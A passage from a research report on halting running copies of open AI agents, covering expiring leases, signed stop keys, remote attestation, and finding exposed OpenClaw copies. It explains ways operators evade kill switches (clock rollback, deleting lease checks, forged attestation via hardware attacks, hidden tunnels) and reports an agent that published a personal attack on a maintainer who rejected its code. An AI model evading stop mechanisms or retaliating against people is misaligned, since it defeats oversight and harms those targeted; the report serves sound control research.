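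Frequent renewal looks worse here, but it helps when the issuer fails by accident. Suppose the issuer's servers go down for 30 hours and every copy renews as soon as they return.

| When copies renew | Time left on the lease when renewals end | How long a copy is down in a 30-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| When the lease runs out | 0 to 24 hours, 12 on average | 6 to 30 hours, 18 on average |
| Every 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours, 21 on average | 6 to 12 hours, 9 on average |
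| Every hour | 23 to 24 hours, 23.5 on average | 6 to 7 hours, 6.5 on average |

A copy keeps running until its lease expires, whether an outage or a deliberate stop prevents renewal. Changing the lease alone therefore can't make deliberate stops faster without shortening the outages a copy can survive. If copies renewed a 36-hour lease every hour, all of them would keep running through the 30-hour outage, but a deliberate stop would take up to 36 hours.

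An issuer can avoid some of these problems by using both methods. A revocation message can stop connected copies within minutes, and the lease later stops unmodified copies that missed the message. Samuel and colleagues recommend the same combination for withdrawing keys, which they call explicit and implicit revocation. Spreading the issuer's servers across several sites would also make a long outage less likely. This matters for security because an attacker who kept the issuer offline for 24 hours could halt every agent without forging anything.

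Clock errors change these times. A copy halts when its own clock reads T, so a clock that is ten minutes slow lets it run ten minutes longer, and a fast clock stops it early. An operator who sets the clock back every evening can use the same lease indefinitely. The agent program could count the hours since the lease arrived instead of reading the date. The only error would then be the ordinary drift of a computer clock, a few seconds a day, but the program would have to keep the count correct through restarts.

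A fork whose maintainer has deleted the lease check keeps running after a refusal to renew, an outage or the expiry date, unless the chip it runs on enforces the lease.

### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accidentally showed how effectively an expiry date can stop software. Firefox loads add-ons, small programs that do things like block advertisements, only if they have a valid signature. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), by Eric Rescorla, the Firefox team's chief technology officer, explains that nearly all of the roughly 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, a signed statement that certifies other signing keys for a fixed period. The certificate expired just after 1 am UTC on 4 May 2019.

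Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so some people lost their add-ons immediately and others many hours later, much as in the lease example. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) puts the number of affected users in the millions.

Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire and planned to replace it, but had not realised that the expiry would disable anything. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traces the confusion partly to an earlier incident, after which the team switched off checks on a different kind of certificate. Nobody had tested how the browser would behave on future dates.

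Restoring the add-ons took longer than disabling them. The root key needed to sign a new certificate was in secure hardware, disconnected from the network, and an engineer had to drive to it. Meanwhile, Mozilla sent out a change to delay browsers' next check and protect users whose add-ons still worked. Less than nine hours after learning of the problem, it began distributing the new certificate through a system normally used for research studies. Most users had the fix after another 6 to 12 hours. The fix did not reach people who had opted out of studies, Firefox for Android, very old versions, or some builds maintained by other organisations. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

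This is encouraging for designers of agent leases because the expiry date disabled software on millions of machines without anybody sending a message, including machines that Mozilla then struggled to reach with the fix. The worry is that an operator could escape a lease by changing the date an open agent uses for the check. Mozilla's engineers worked on a patch that would have made the same change to Firefox as a second fix, though they did not need it in the end.

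*All extensions disabled due to expiration of intermediate signing cert* (2019), a bug report by a user called braiamp, also gives some evidence of clock error. It cites Reddit users who lost their add-ons early and said their clocks were a day ahead.

### Bitcoin's alert key

Bitcoin's developers once had a signed emergency channel and chose to remove it. Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on thousands of independently operated computers, called nodes. Its pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, built in a way to warn all their operators: anyone with the secret alert key could send a signed message that nodes would relay to each other and display. In very early versions, a message could also make the software stop transacting.

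In September 2016 the developer Gregory Maxwell proposed retiring the key in the mailing-list thread *Completing the retirement of the alert system*. Bitcoin Core, the main version of the software, had already dropped the alert system, but older nodes still accepted messages signed with the key. Several people had copies, and nothing in a message showed which of them had sent it, so one holder could send a false alert and let another take the blame. There was also good reason to think the key had leaked. Another developer, Wladimir van der Laan, wrote that "no one can know who it has spread to over all those years". One developer had given it to the exchange Mt. Gox. Intruders later broke into the exchange's systems, and Japanese police took its chief executive's equipment.

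Maxwell also worried that the key gave people the wrong idea of who governed Bitcoin. A few months earlier, an employee of the company Bloq had promoted a scheme for developers to use the alert system to change the network's mining difficulty remotely. Maxwell thought most users would have found this abhorrent, but that having a master key made it seem natural.

Maxwell also found the key in a few rival currencies whose developers had copied Bitcoin's code, and he asked the developers to remove it. Forks of an agent could inherit a stop key in the same way, leaving their operators subject to an authority they had never chosen or heard of.

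Retiring the key took nearly two years. In January 2017 the developers sent a final alert, meant to override all others and show a fixed warning that the key was compromised. They published the key itself in 2018, reasoning that a signature proves nothing once everyone can produce it. Someone in the thread had asked why they should wait to publish it after the final alert, and Maxwell replied that a node that had been offline might otherwise first receive a scammer's alert telling its owner to install malicious software.

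*Alert Key and Alert System Vulnerabilities Disclosure*, which accompanied the key, describes flaws that the developers found while preparing to release it. Nodes stored every alert without limit, so a keyholder could crash them by sending enough large ones. The final alert was meant to protect nodes and be impossible to cancel, but a keyholder could cancel it because nodes checked whether a new alert cancelled existing ones before checking whether an existing alert blocked the new one. By the time of the disclosure, less than 4% of nodes were vulnerable. But for years a keyholder could have used this emergency channel to knock nodes offline, and hardly anyone had examined it because developers rarely used it.

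### How fast an update spreads: colors.js and faker.js

A signed channel can stop only the copies it reaches. In January 2022 the developer Marak Squires sabotaged two of his own popular JavaScript packages, colors and faker. The episode provides unusually good measurements of how quickly a bad update spreads and how quickly people stop using it. A signature would not have prevented the sabotage, because Squires was the legitimate publisher.

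JavaScript programmers download packages, which are pieces of shared code, from a registry called npm. *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), by the programmer Russ Cox on research!rsc, counts 18,971 packages that depended directly on a package called colors and 2,751 on one called faker. A sabotaged new version of colors printed garbage to the screen. Anyone who installed a package that depended on colors while that version was available was likely to get it too, because npm prefers the newest version that a package's requirements allow.

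*After the Advisory*, by Ringland and Wetter, traces the next three days using data from Google's Open Source Insights project. More than 100,000 packages depended on colors, directly or through other packages, and about half of those were affected. When Squires released version 1.4.1, nearly every package that used the 1.4 series switched to it at once. Within 72 hours npm had removed the bad versions, which moved all remaining packages back to safe ones. Before the removal, 43% of the affected packages had already stopped using the bad versions, mostly by pinning colors to an exact older version. Maintainers of just over 1% of the affected packages made all of these fixes, and the rest of that 43% picked them up automatically.

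In *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at 146 code repositories that depended on colors and found that only 15% had abandoned it, though they note that some of the others may have been inactive. Authority over future versions of faker passed from its creator to a team of developers from several companies, who still maintain it.

Java packages behave differently because they usually specify one version of each dependency. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in log4j, a Java logging package, which affected more than 17,000 other packages. A fixed version came out almost immediately. Ringland and Wetter report that about 13% of affected packages had dealt with the problem after just under a week, 25% after ten days and 40% after several months. Two agents with equally good signatures could therefore have very different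 values of r, the share of copies that a stop signal reaches in the formula N(1 − rck), depending on whether they update by default.

These figures describe which version a new installation would receive. A program already running would have kept its old copy of colors until the owner reinstalled or updated it. If a developer tried to stop an agent by publishing a version that quits, copies that never restarted or checked for updates would keep running. Operators could also quickly escape the automatic update by pinning the previous version.

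### Mozi, August 2023

Somebody has used a signed message to disable many copies of a program at once. The program, Mozi, linked routers, cameras and video recorders into a botnet whose members passed orders to each other instead of relying on a central server. It had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019, according to The Record. Its activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* describes the botnet as almost entirely eliminated that month.

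On 27 September, researchers at the security company ESET found the cause, which they describe on their site WeLiveSecurity. Someone had sent Mozi's bots a control message eight times, each time telling them to download and install an update. The message was signed with Mozi's own private key. The update stopped the original malware, replaced it, disabled some services, including remote login, and blocked access to various ports, the numbered channels through which other computers connect. It also kept the original's ability to start again when the device restarted.

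ESET suggests the sender may have been Mozi's creators or Chinese law enforcement, perhaps with the creators' forced cooperation. The Record reports that China had arrested the creators in 2021, which would have given police access to people who knew the key, but the shutdown came about two years later. ESET takes the week between the shutdowns in India and China as a sign of planning. A careful sender might well try a risky update on one country first, but that would be true of either suspect. The signature doesn't identify the sender, because anyone with a copy of the key, including a thief, could have produced it.

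Mozi's creators presumably made bots check signatures to keep rivals from taking over the botnet. That check made the shutdown so effective, because the bots were unmodified and accepted the order. Most owners of the infected devices didn't know Mozi was there and had no reason to protect it from a stop message. An agent's operator, by contrast, knows the agent is running and may want to keep it running.

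The order that stopped the Mozi botnet was an ordinary software update, so the sender could have used the same key to install new malware on every bot that accepted it.

### Who should hold the key

An emergency channel for an agent should use separate keys for stopping and updating it. Someone who steals an update key can run any program on the operator's machine, whereas a stolen stop key can only be used to cause an outage. An outage might still be serious for a hospital's scheduling agent, but the damage is limited, and the hospital can restart the agent once it has removed the stolen key.

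On 4 August 2026 a self-spreading program used stolen credentials from twelve organisations to publish 2,234 malicious package versions on npm, according to SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise*. It stole more credentials from the machines it reached and left behind a program that would run an attacker's command if GitHub revoked a stolen login token. Revoking a token, which defenders usually treat as the safe response, could therefore set off a second attack.

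Several keyholders are better than one. *The giant security hole in auto-updating software* suggests giving keys to six people and requiring three of them to sign, partly because a criminal could threaten one employee's family. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year and a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, independently of the others. With one holder, the chance of misuse is 5% and the chance that a needed stop command can't be sent is 20%. Requiring three of six signatures lowers these to about 0.2% and 1.7%.

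Both figures would be too optimistic if the holders all worked for one company, because a single court order or break-in could then affect all six. Holders in different organisations and countries are harder to coerce together, though they would probably take longer to agree. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a separate remedy for secret coercion, in which clients accept a signed statement only after many independent servers have also seen and signed it. A government could still force the keyholders to halt a critic's agents, but the order would probably come to light at once.

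Having no key avoids these dangers. Bitcoin's developers reasonably preferred that, since their users could learn of emergencies from the news and a central authority contradicted the network's purpose. The case for a key is stronger when software acts by itself and can do damage before its operator knows anything is wrong. For such agents, a channel that can only stop them seems safer than none if it has several independent keyholders and a public record of its use, and if each operator can choose whether to accept it. Operators who mean harm will decline, but they would also have removed a compulsory channel.

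### Open agents in December 2026

No widely used open agent, including OpenClaw, appears to have a publicly documented way for its developer to send running copies a signed order to halt. Developers can publish new versions and registries can withdraw bad ones, but these steps mainly affect copies that people install or update afterwards.

Recent work on signing AI software has concentrated on where packages come from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a chain of signatures that would let users trace an AI package as it moves between registries. It points out that TUF assumes a single trusted repository and cannot establish a registry's identity. Better tracing would make it harder to pass off a malicious copy as the original, but it would not let the original developer stop a fork that its maintainer openly publishes in another registry with different keys.

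An organisation that runs many agents could issue its own 24-hour leases without waiting for the agents' developers. It would keep the keys among its own staff and install only agent programs that check for a valid lease. It could then reliably stop its own copies, since it controls the machines and has no wish to remove the check. Another company that deals with those agents over the internet would still have to trust that the check is in place, because a modified agent can send exactly the same messages as an unmodified one.

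## Remote attestation and refusing service to unapproved builds

In remote attestation, the hardware running an agent produces a signed report of the software the machine has loaded, and a company examines this report before deciding whether to deal with the agent. The report is harder for the agent's operator to alter than the agent's messages. The company runs the check on its own server, so the operator can't delete it the way they could delete a lease check from their own copy of the agent.

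### How a service checks a distant machine

The standard terms come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide what the machine may do. A bank, for example, might refuse transactions from any system it does not know to be in a good state. The bank can run its own verifier or use another organisation's.

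The attester needs a component that its owner cannot simply reprogram to give false reports. Some computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores a record of the software loaded as the machine starts. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose contents the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Either can sign reports with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.

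Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent tries to book a blood test through a laboratory's booking service. The service sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The agent's hardware returns a signed report containing the nonce and a hash of the software it loaded, called a measurement. The service checks that the signature traces back to a manufacturer it trusts and that the nonce matches, since an old report would contain a different one. It also checks that the measurement is on its list of approved builds and that nobody has revoked the build or the hardware's key. If every check passes, the service accepts the booking.

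*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same procedure to a system that assesses grant applications. It points out that the evidence is only as reliable as the TEE, the manufacturer's signing arrangements and the approved list. An out-of-date list would let a withdrawn build through.

Attestation adds only a small delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the whole exchange on a server with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia H200, a chip for running AI models. The service has to tie the report to its connection, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains. Otherwise it could check one program and then send its data to another.

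### Why one changed line changes the measurement

Suppose a settings file contains only the character 1, which means the agent's stop check is on. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns this file into a fingerprint that begins 6b86b273. If the operator changes the 1 to a 0, the fingerprint begins 5feceb66.

An agent has many files, so the machine combines their fingerprints into one. In a toy version, each part of the agent has a number, and the machine starts with a total of zero. For each part in turn, it multiplies the total by 10, adds the part's number, divides by 97, and keeps the remainder as the new total.

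| Version | Code | Weights | System prompt | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved build | 12 | 34 | 56 | 44 |
| One line of code changed | 13 | 34 | 56 | 47 |
| One weight file changed | 12 | 35 | 56 | 54 |

A service needs only the approved total, 44, to detect either change. In this toy example, anyone could find other numbers that also give 44, but nobody knows a practical way to find another input with the same SHA-256 hash.

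To hash a file, the machine has to read every byte of it. At two gigabytes a second, that would take nearly 12 minutes for Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights and about seven seconds for a 13.5-gigabyte model that fits on a laptop. The machine could hash the weights once, when it loads the model, and reuse the result in later reports.

### Removing a build from the approved list

Suppose the laboratory learns that version 4.2 of the scheduling agent sometimes cancels other patients' appointments. It removes that version's measurement from its approved list. The next time a copy of version 4.2 connects, the service refuses the copy, even though its report is still genuine.

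The agent keeps running and can still read the hospital's files and use any other service that accepts it, so in the formula N(1 − rck) this method may not reduce the number of running copies at all. It only takes away what the participating services provide. But the laboratory doesn't have to find the copies or send them anything. If a thousand services share one approved list, removing version 4.2 from the list blocks copies of that version from all of those services, even when the copies' operators are unknown.

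How quickly services cut off a withdrawn build depends on how they receive the verifier's result. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passport model, in which the verifier gives the attester a signed result that it can show to many services. If the passport is valid for 24 hours, a withdrawn build may keep its access for up to 24 hours. This resembles the leases discussed earlier, except that the services enforce the expiry date. In the background-check model, the service sends the attester's evidence to the verifier. A withdrawal then takes effect at the next check, but the service cannot admit new attesters while the verifier is offline.

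A service can also check during a session. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that looks up the state of a kill switch before authorising each action, so a stop blocks the agent's next action even if its credentials remain valid for hours. The lookup delays every action, so it has to be fast.

Keylime, an open-source attestation system, monitors machines continuously and sends a revocation notice when one no longer matches its expected state. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that experiments by Ruffin and co-authors found that unexpected operating-system updates can make a healthy machine fail the check. A hospital that installed a routine update could therefore lose its laboratory bookings overnight, much as Firefox users lost their add-ons.

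Attestation could also stop the machine itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh, satisfactory attestation results. Its purpose is to free devices from malware that blocks updates. On a machine running an agent, the timer would enforce a lease even if the operator had rewritten all the software, but an operator who objected could buy a machine without this timer.

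### What to measure in an agent

A hash of an ordinary program's code covers most of what determines its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that an attacker can inject text into the prompt, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the model.

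| Part | What the machine can measure | What can change without altering the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Program files as they load | Add-ons that the agent downloads later |
| Model weights | Weight files, if the model runs on the attested machine | A hosted model, which its provider can replace |
| System prompt | The text of the prompt | Instructions in emails and documents that the agent reads |
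| Tools | Local tool files and the addresses of remote tools | The software behind a remote address |

Measuring the weights properly requires evidence from both the main processor and the chip that runs the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip each supply a signed report, and the Nvidia chip releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass. This is data-centre equipment, and most personal computers, where copies are hardest to switch off, cannot produce comparable evidence for an agent and its model.

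All these parts also make approved lists harder to maintain. If operators use 20 releases of an agent program with 30 models and 50 system prompts, a list with one hash for each combination would need up to 30,000 entries. A list with a separate hash for each part would need only 100, but a service might then accept a combination that nobody had tested. Operators also write their own prompts, and changing a single word gives a new hash. Most services would probably have to ignore the prompt or accept whatever the operator's organisation had approved.

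Even a complete measurement describes only what the machine had loaded at the time. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an attester's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence. More frequent checks detect changed files sooner, but they would not detect someone using an email to persuade an approved agent to do something harmful, because the files would stay the same.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

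In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried attestation on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that deleted Yue's emails. They wanted to help people who use an agent that somebody else runs. These users can't tell whether the developer is running an advertised guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls.

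In this design, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay private, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE can sign a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and check the report without contacting anyone.

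The researchers ran this on Amazon's cloud with GPT-5.1 as the model and connected the agent to the messaging service Telegram. To test the checks, they changed one line of the guardrail ten times, one byte of the report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The checks detected every change.

The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer with the TEE, and the team reported an average of 34%. Producing a report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The cost rose more sharply because the TEE required a machine with more memory. An ordinary small server cost about one cent an hour, or $7.50 over a 30-day month, while the machine with the TEE cost 19 cents an hour, or about $138 a month. A company could easily afford that for one important agent, but a hobbyist might not want to pay it.

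A valid report proves that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may be poor. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail for unsafe content, caught only 54% of unsafe material in the team's test. A malicious developer can also study the public code for ways around it. The TEE does not measure the private agent, so a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which would rule out many useful agents. They also trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. The TEE did not cover GPT-5.1, which ran on its provider's computers.

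The same design could show that a stop function is in place, though they did not test this. A developer would put a lease check in the wrapper, and services would deal only with agents whose reports contained the wrapper's measurement. An operator could still delete the lease check, but the measurement would change and those services would refuse the agent. But many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own, according to Birkholz and colleagues, so an operator might set the time back. The wrapper could avoid relying on the clock by sending a nonce to the lease issuer and requiring a signed reply before it continued.

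### Other attestation systems for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) describes Omega, a system that measures more of the agent. Omega runs on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips. It combines measurements of the agent's code, its model and any adapters (small files that modify a model's weights) into one identity, and it checks each tool call against a written policy. Starting a separate protected machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents inside one machine and reuses the measurements of shared parts. The design relies on each component behaving as measured after it passes the measurement check.

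Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use the word attestation differently. Their system, AEGIS, monitors an agent on a research computing cluster and compares its activity with the files, network addresses and tools that its task should require. After a serious violation, AEGIS can suspend or end the agent's job, so it is a true kill switch. It detected all four kinds of attack that they implemented, typically in under a second. But it can end jobs only because the defenders control the cluster, so it could not stop an agent on somebody's home computer.

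*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) comes closest to letting one organisation turn away another's altered agents, but it has only been simulated. Each organisation records the approved model, tools and system prompt for its own agents, and an organisation that receives a request checks the calling agent against that record. In tests with 14 kinds of attack, the full set of defences raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The defences stopped every attack that swapped the agent's model, but none when the checks on the agent's set-up were removed. For attacks involving a compromised partner organisation, blocking that partner altogether raised the share stopped from 37% to 93%.

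These tests ran in a single program, which compared the values directly instead of getting a signed report from hardware. The system added 174 millionths of a second per request, while producing a real report in Proof-of-Guardrail took more than 500 times as long. The simulation also checked an agent only when its request first arrived, and did not check any other agents the request was later passed to.

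In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) linked a signed record of an agent's action to an attestation report, using a software imitation of a TPM and a stand-in for the model's hash. The test detected a swapped model, an old report and a forged record. This shows that the steps work together, but gives little evidence about security on real hardware. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose a policy framework for agents' identities that includes hardware attestation, but they have not built it.

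Forough, Kogias and Haddadi's 2026 survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, found no established system that protects a whole agent, although some of the hardware is ready for limited use. Protecting the model does not automatically protect the agent's memory, tools or messages to other agents. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain reviewed several open-source tools for managing agents and found none that lets one organisation check the model and tools of another's agent. Removing a build from an approved list would therefore have little effect today, because hardly any services could act on the removal.

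### Approved agents that misbehave and services that don't ask

An approved measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Yue's agent could have passed every check while it was deleting her emails, since nothing in her account suggests that anyone had tampered with it. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so even a build that behaved well in testing may behave differently in use.

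A service can confirm that an agent's hash matches the one its developer registered, but that gives little assurance if the code is private and nobody outside the company has read it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having an AI model inspect the code inside a TEE and issue a score tied to the hash, so that outsiders can rely on an audit without seeing the code. However, the inspecting model might miss a disabled stop function.

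An agent that fails the check can also try another service. If 20 email providers could each give it a mailbox, and each independently has a 90% chance of requiring attestation, there is still an 88% chance that at least one does not require it. Refusal works much better when the service is hard to replace. An agent that manages a hospital's bookings needs that hospital's booking system, and one that moves its operator's savings needs the bank that holds them.

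Services that required attestation would also lose customers, because most deal with people as well as agents, and a person's laptop usually cannot attest to what it is running. If a website lets people without attestation in through an ordinary browser, an unapproved agent can try to get in the same way. Attestation is more practical on connections meant only for software, where the service can set stricter conditions.

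### Hardware makers as gatekeepers, and attacks on their chips

Sokolov argues that hardware attestation shifts a service's trust from the agent's operator to the manufacturer whose key backs the report, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. If the manufacturer revoked a chip's key, perhaps under a government order, every agent on that chip could lose access to services that require attestation, whatever software it was running.

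Cloud companies can have similar power. *SoK* (2025), a review of protected machines in public clouds, found that one Microsoft Azure service relied on a closed-source component that customers could not attest, so they had to trust Microsoft. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that recent policy work, including recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies, calls for open-source firmware and standard protocols so that outsiders can do their own checks. These changes would let more people look for flaws or hidden controls, but the manufacturer would still hold the keys that make an attestation report acceptable.

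In autumn 2025, three pieces of research showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with inexpensive equipment.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Intel | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Under $1,000 |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both Battering RAM and WireTap. The Hacker News (2025) reports the cost of TEE.fail and quotes its discoverers, who found that keys extracted with it could also be used to compromise Nvidia's protections. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers extracted a secret attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status.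 Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that the machine is not running.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against such physical attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that these attacks remained out of scope. AMD said the same about Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no fixes for either. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes, with release dates in December 2025, for a different physical attack that was also out of scope.

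Their position is reasonable for a cloud customer who worries about a remote intruder or a curious administrator, because data centres have locks and guards. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to stop open agents, because the person most likely to forge a report is the operator, who may keep the machine at home and has plenty of time to open it. Anyone with a stolen key could also forge many reports until somebody noticed and revoked it. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack on AMD processors, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host forge reports without physical access.

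Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can trust only particular devices, such as those on its own premises. A service could therefore accept reports only from machines in data centres it knows. This would make physical attacks harder, but it would exclude everyone who runs an agent at home. It would also add less control than it seems to, because a data centre's operator can already switch off an agent running there.

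### Legitimate forks

If services required attestation from every agent, they would turn away harmless modified copies along with dangerous ones. A volunteer who translates an agent into Welsh changes its hash, and so does a hospital that repairs a security flaw before the original developer does. Both would lose access until somebody approved their builds, while a vulnerable older version might still be on the approved list. Large companies could pay for quick reviews, but small projects would have to wait. This is a serious objection because the freedom to modify the software is the main reason for publishing it.

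One answer is to let more people maintain lists of approved builds. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a piece of software was built, relies on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical result. An independent reviewer can read a fork's code, rebuild it and confirm that the hash matches. Third parties can then publish signed lists, and a service can choose which ones to accept. The original developer would no longer control approval, but reviewers need money and time, and most services might settle on the same one or two lists for convenience.

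Services could also measure less of each agent by using a wrapper like the one in Proof-of-Guardrail, requiring only an approved stop function and leaving the rest to the agent's maintainer. The Welsh translation would pass without a new review as long as it ran inside the standard wrapper. Reviewers would have far less code to examine, but the wrapper would have to resist whatever code the fork contained, which is harder than supervising a text prompt.

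A service can give reduced privileges to systems that cannot attest, as Birkholz and colleagues allow, instead of refusing them entirely. A code registry could let any agent download packages and require attestation only from those that publish them, and a bank could set a low spending limit for unapproved builds. People who cannot afford suitable hardware would still be at a disadvantage, so a general legal requirement for attestation would be hard to justify with today's equipment. But it seems fair to ask for attestation for a few actions that can do great damage, such as controlling a power grid or releasing an update to millions of machines.

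## Finding running copies and cutting off what they depend on

An agent that fails a service's checks still has a computer, a model and a network connection. Most operators get at least one of these from another company, which can cut it off. But the company has to know which of its customers is running the agent, and an outsider who wants the agent stopped has to know which company to ask.

### Counting OpenClaw from outside

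OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, through port 18789. In early 2026 many operators opened the program's control page to the internet, some by mistake and some on purpose. Security companies could find these copies by trying large numbers of internet addresses and checking what replied.

On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, according to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation. Six days later, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies, a rise from about 1,000 in less than a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another security company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 copies at 28,663 internet addresses. By 12 February, SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000, according to Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration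 fuels takeover risk*.

Counts of live copies in late March differ widely. The security blog CyberDesserts found 63,070 in Censys's data on 31 March (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites checks from about the same time that found roughly 500,000, eight times as many. Some of the gap may arise because some scanners recognise a program by small details of its replies, while others count only machines that state the program's name. CyberDesserts notes that these two methods can give results that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

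If the counts of 135,000 and 63,070 are comparable, the number of visible copies fell by 53% in about six weeks. This doesn't show that half the agents stopped, because an agent disappears from the scan when its operator closes the port, but keeps running with the same powers. The number of running copies may have grown, because the project was still gaining users. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that work on OpenClaw's main code and the creation of new add-ons peaked in the spring.

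Scans also miss any copy that its operator reaches through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends for remote access, because the tunnel leaves nothing for a scanner to find. Other operators use a similar service from the network company Cloudflare, and Censys knew of no public figures for how many. Censys's January search looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after two earlier names for OpenClaw, so it would have missed any fork whose operator had changed the page's title.

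A scan that finds a copy gives its internet address but not the operator's name. The address belongs to a hosting company or an internet provider, which usually knows who pays the bill but will not normally tell a stranger. The researcher in MITRE's report was able to read stored passwords and give the agents orders by chat, so anyone who found one of the pages in the report could have bypassed the operator. An outsider could have halted an agent the same way, but only by breaking into somebody else's computer.

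### MJ Rathbun and its anonymous operator

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python graphing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part. The agent looked up his past work and personal information and published an attack of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh describes the incident in a blog post that appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

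Shambaugh could learn a good deal about the agent's behaviour because it worked in public on GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity record. In a later post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The regular activity suggested that a program was doing the work, but the record did not show who had started it, where it was running or which model it used.

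The agent's accounts did little to help identify its operator. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified X account, and OpenClaw required no registration. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by posting a code through one of the agent's accounts. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that, days after the attack, the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it.

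Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down. That was true of OpenClaw agents in general, but several parties could have interfered with this one. GitHub could have suspended the account the agent used to submit code and post comments. The companies that supplied its models could have refused its requests, if they had known which requests came from it. The operator could have stopped it at any time.

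The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh's follow-up post, also in the AI Incident Database, summarizes what they told him. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal data. They had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it was doing. Most of their instructions were five to ten words long, and after the attack they told it only to "act more professional". They did not explain why they had left it running for six more days.

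None of this can be checked against the operator's own records. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an AI.

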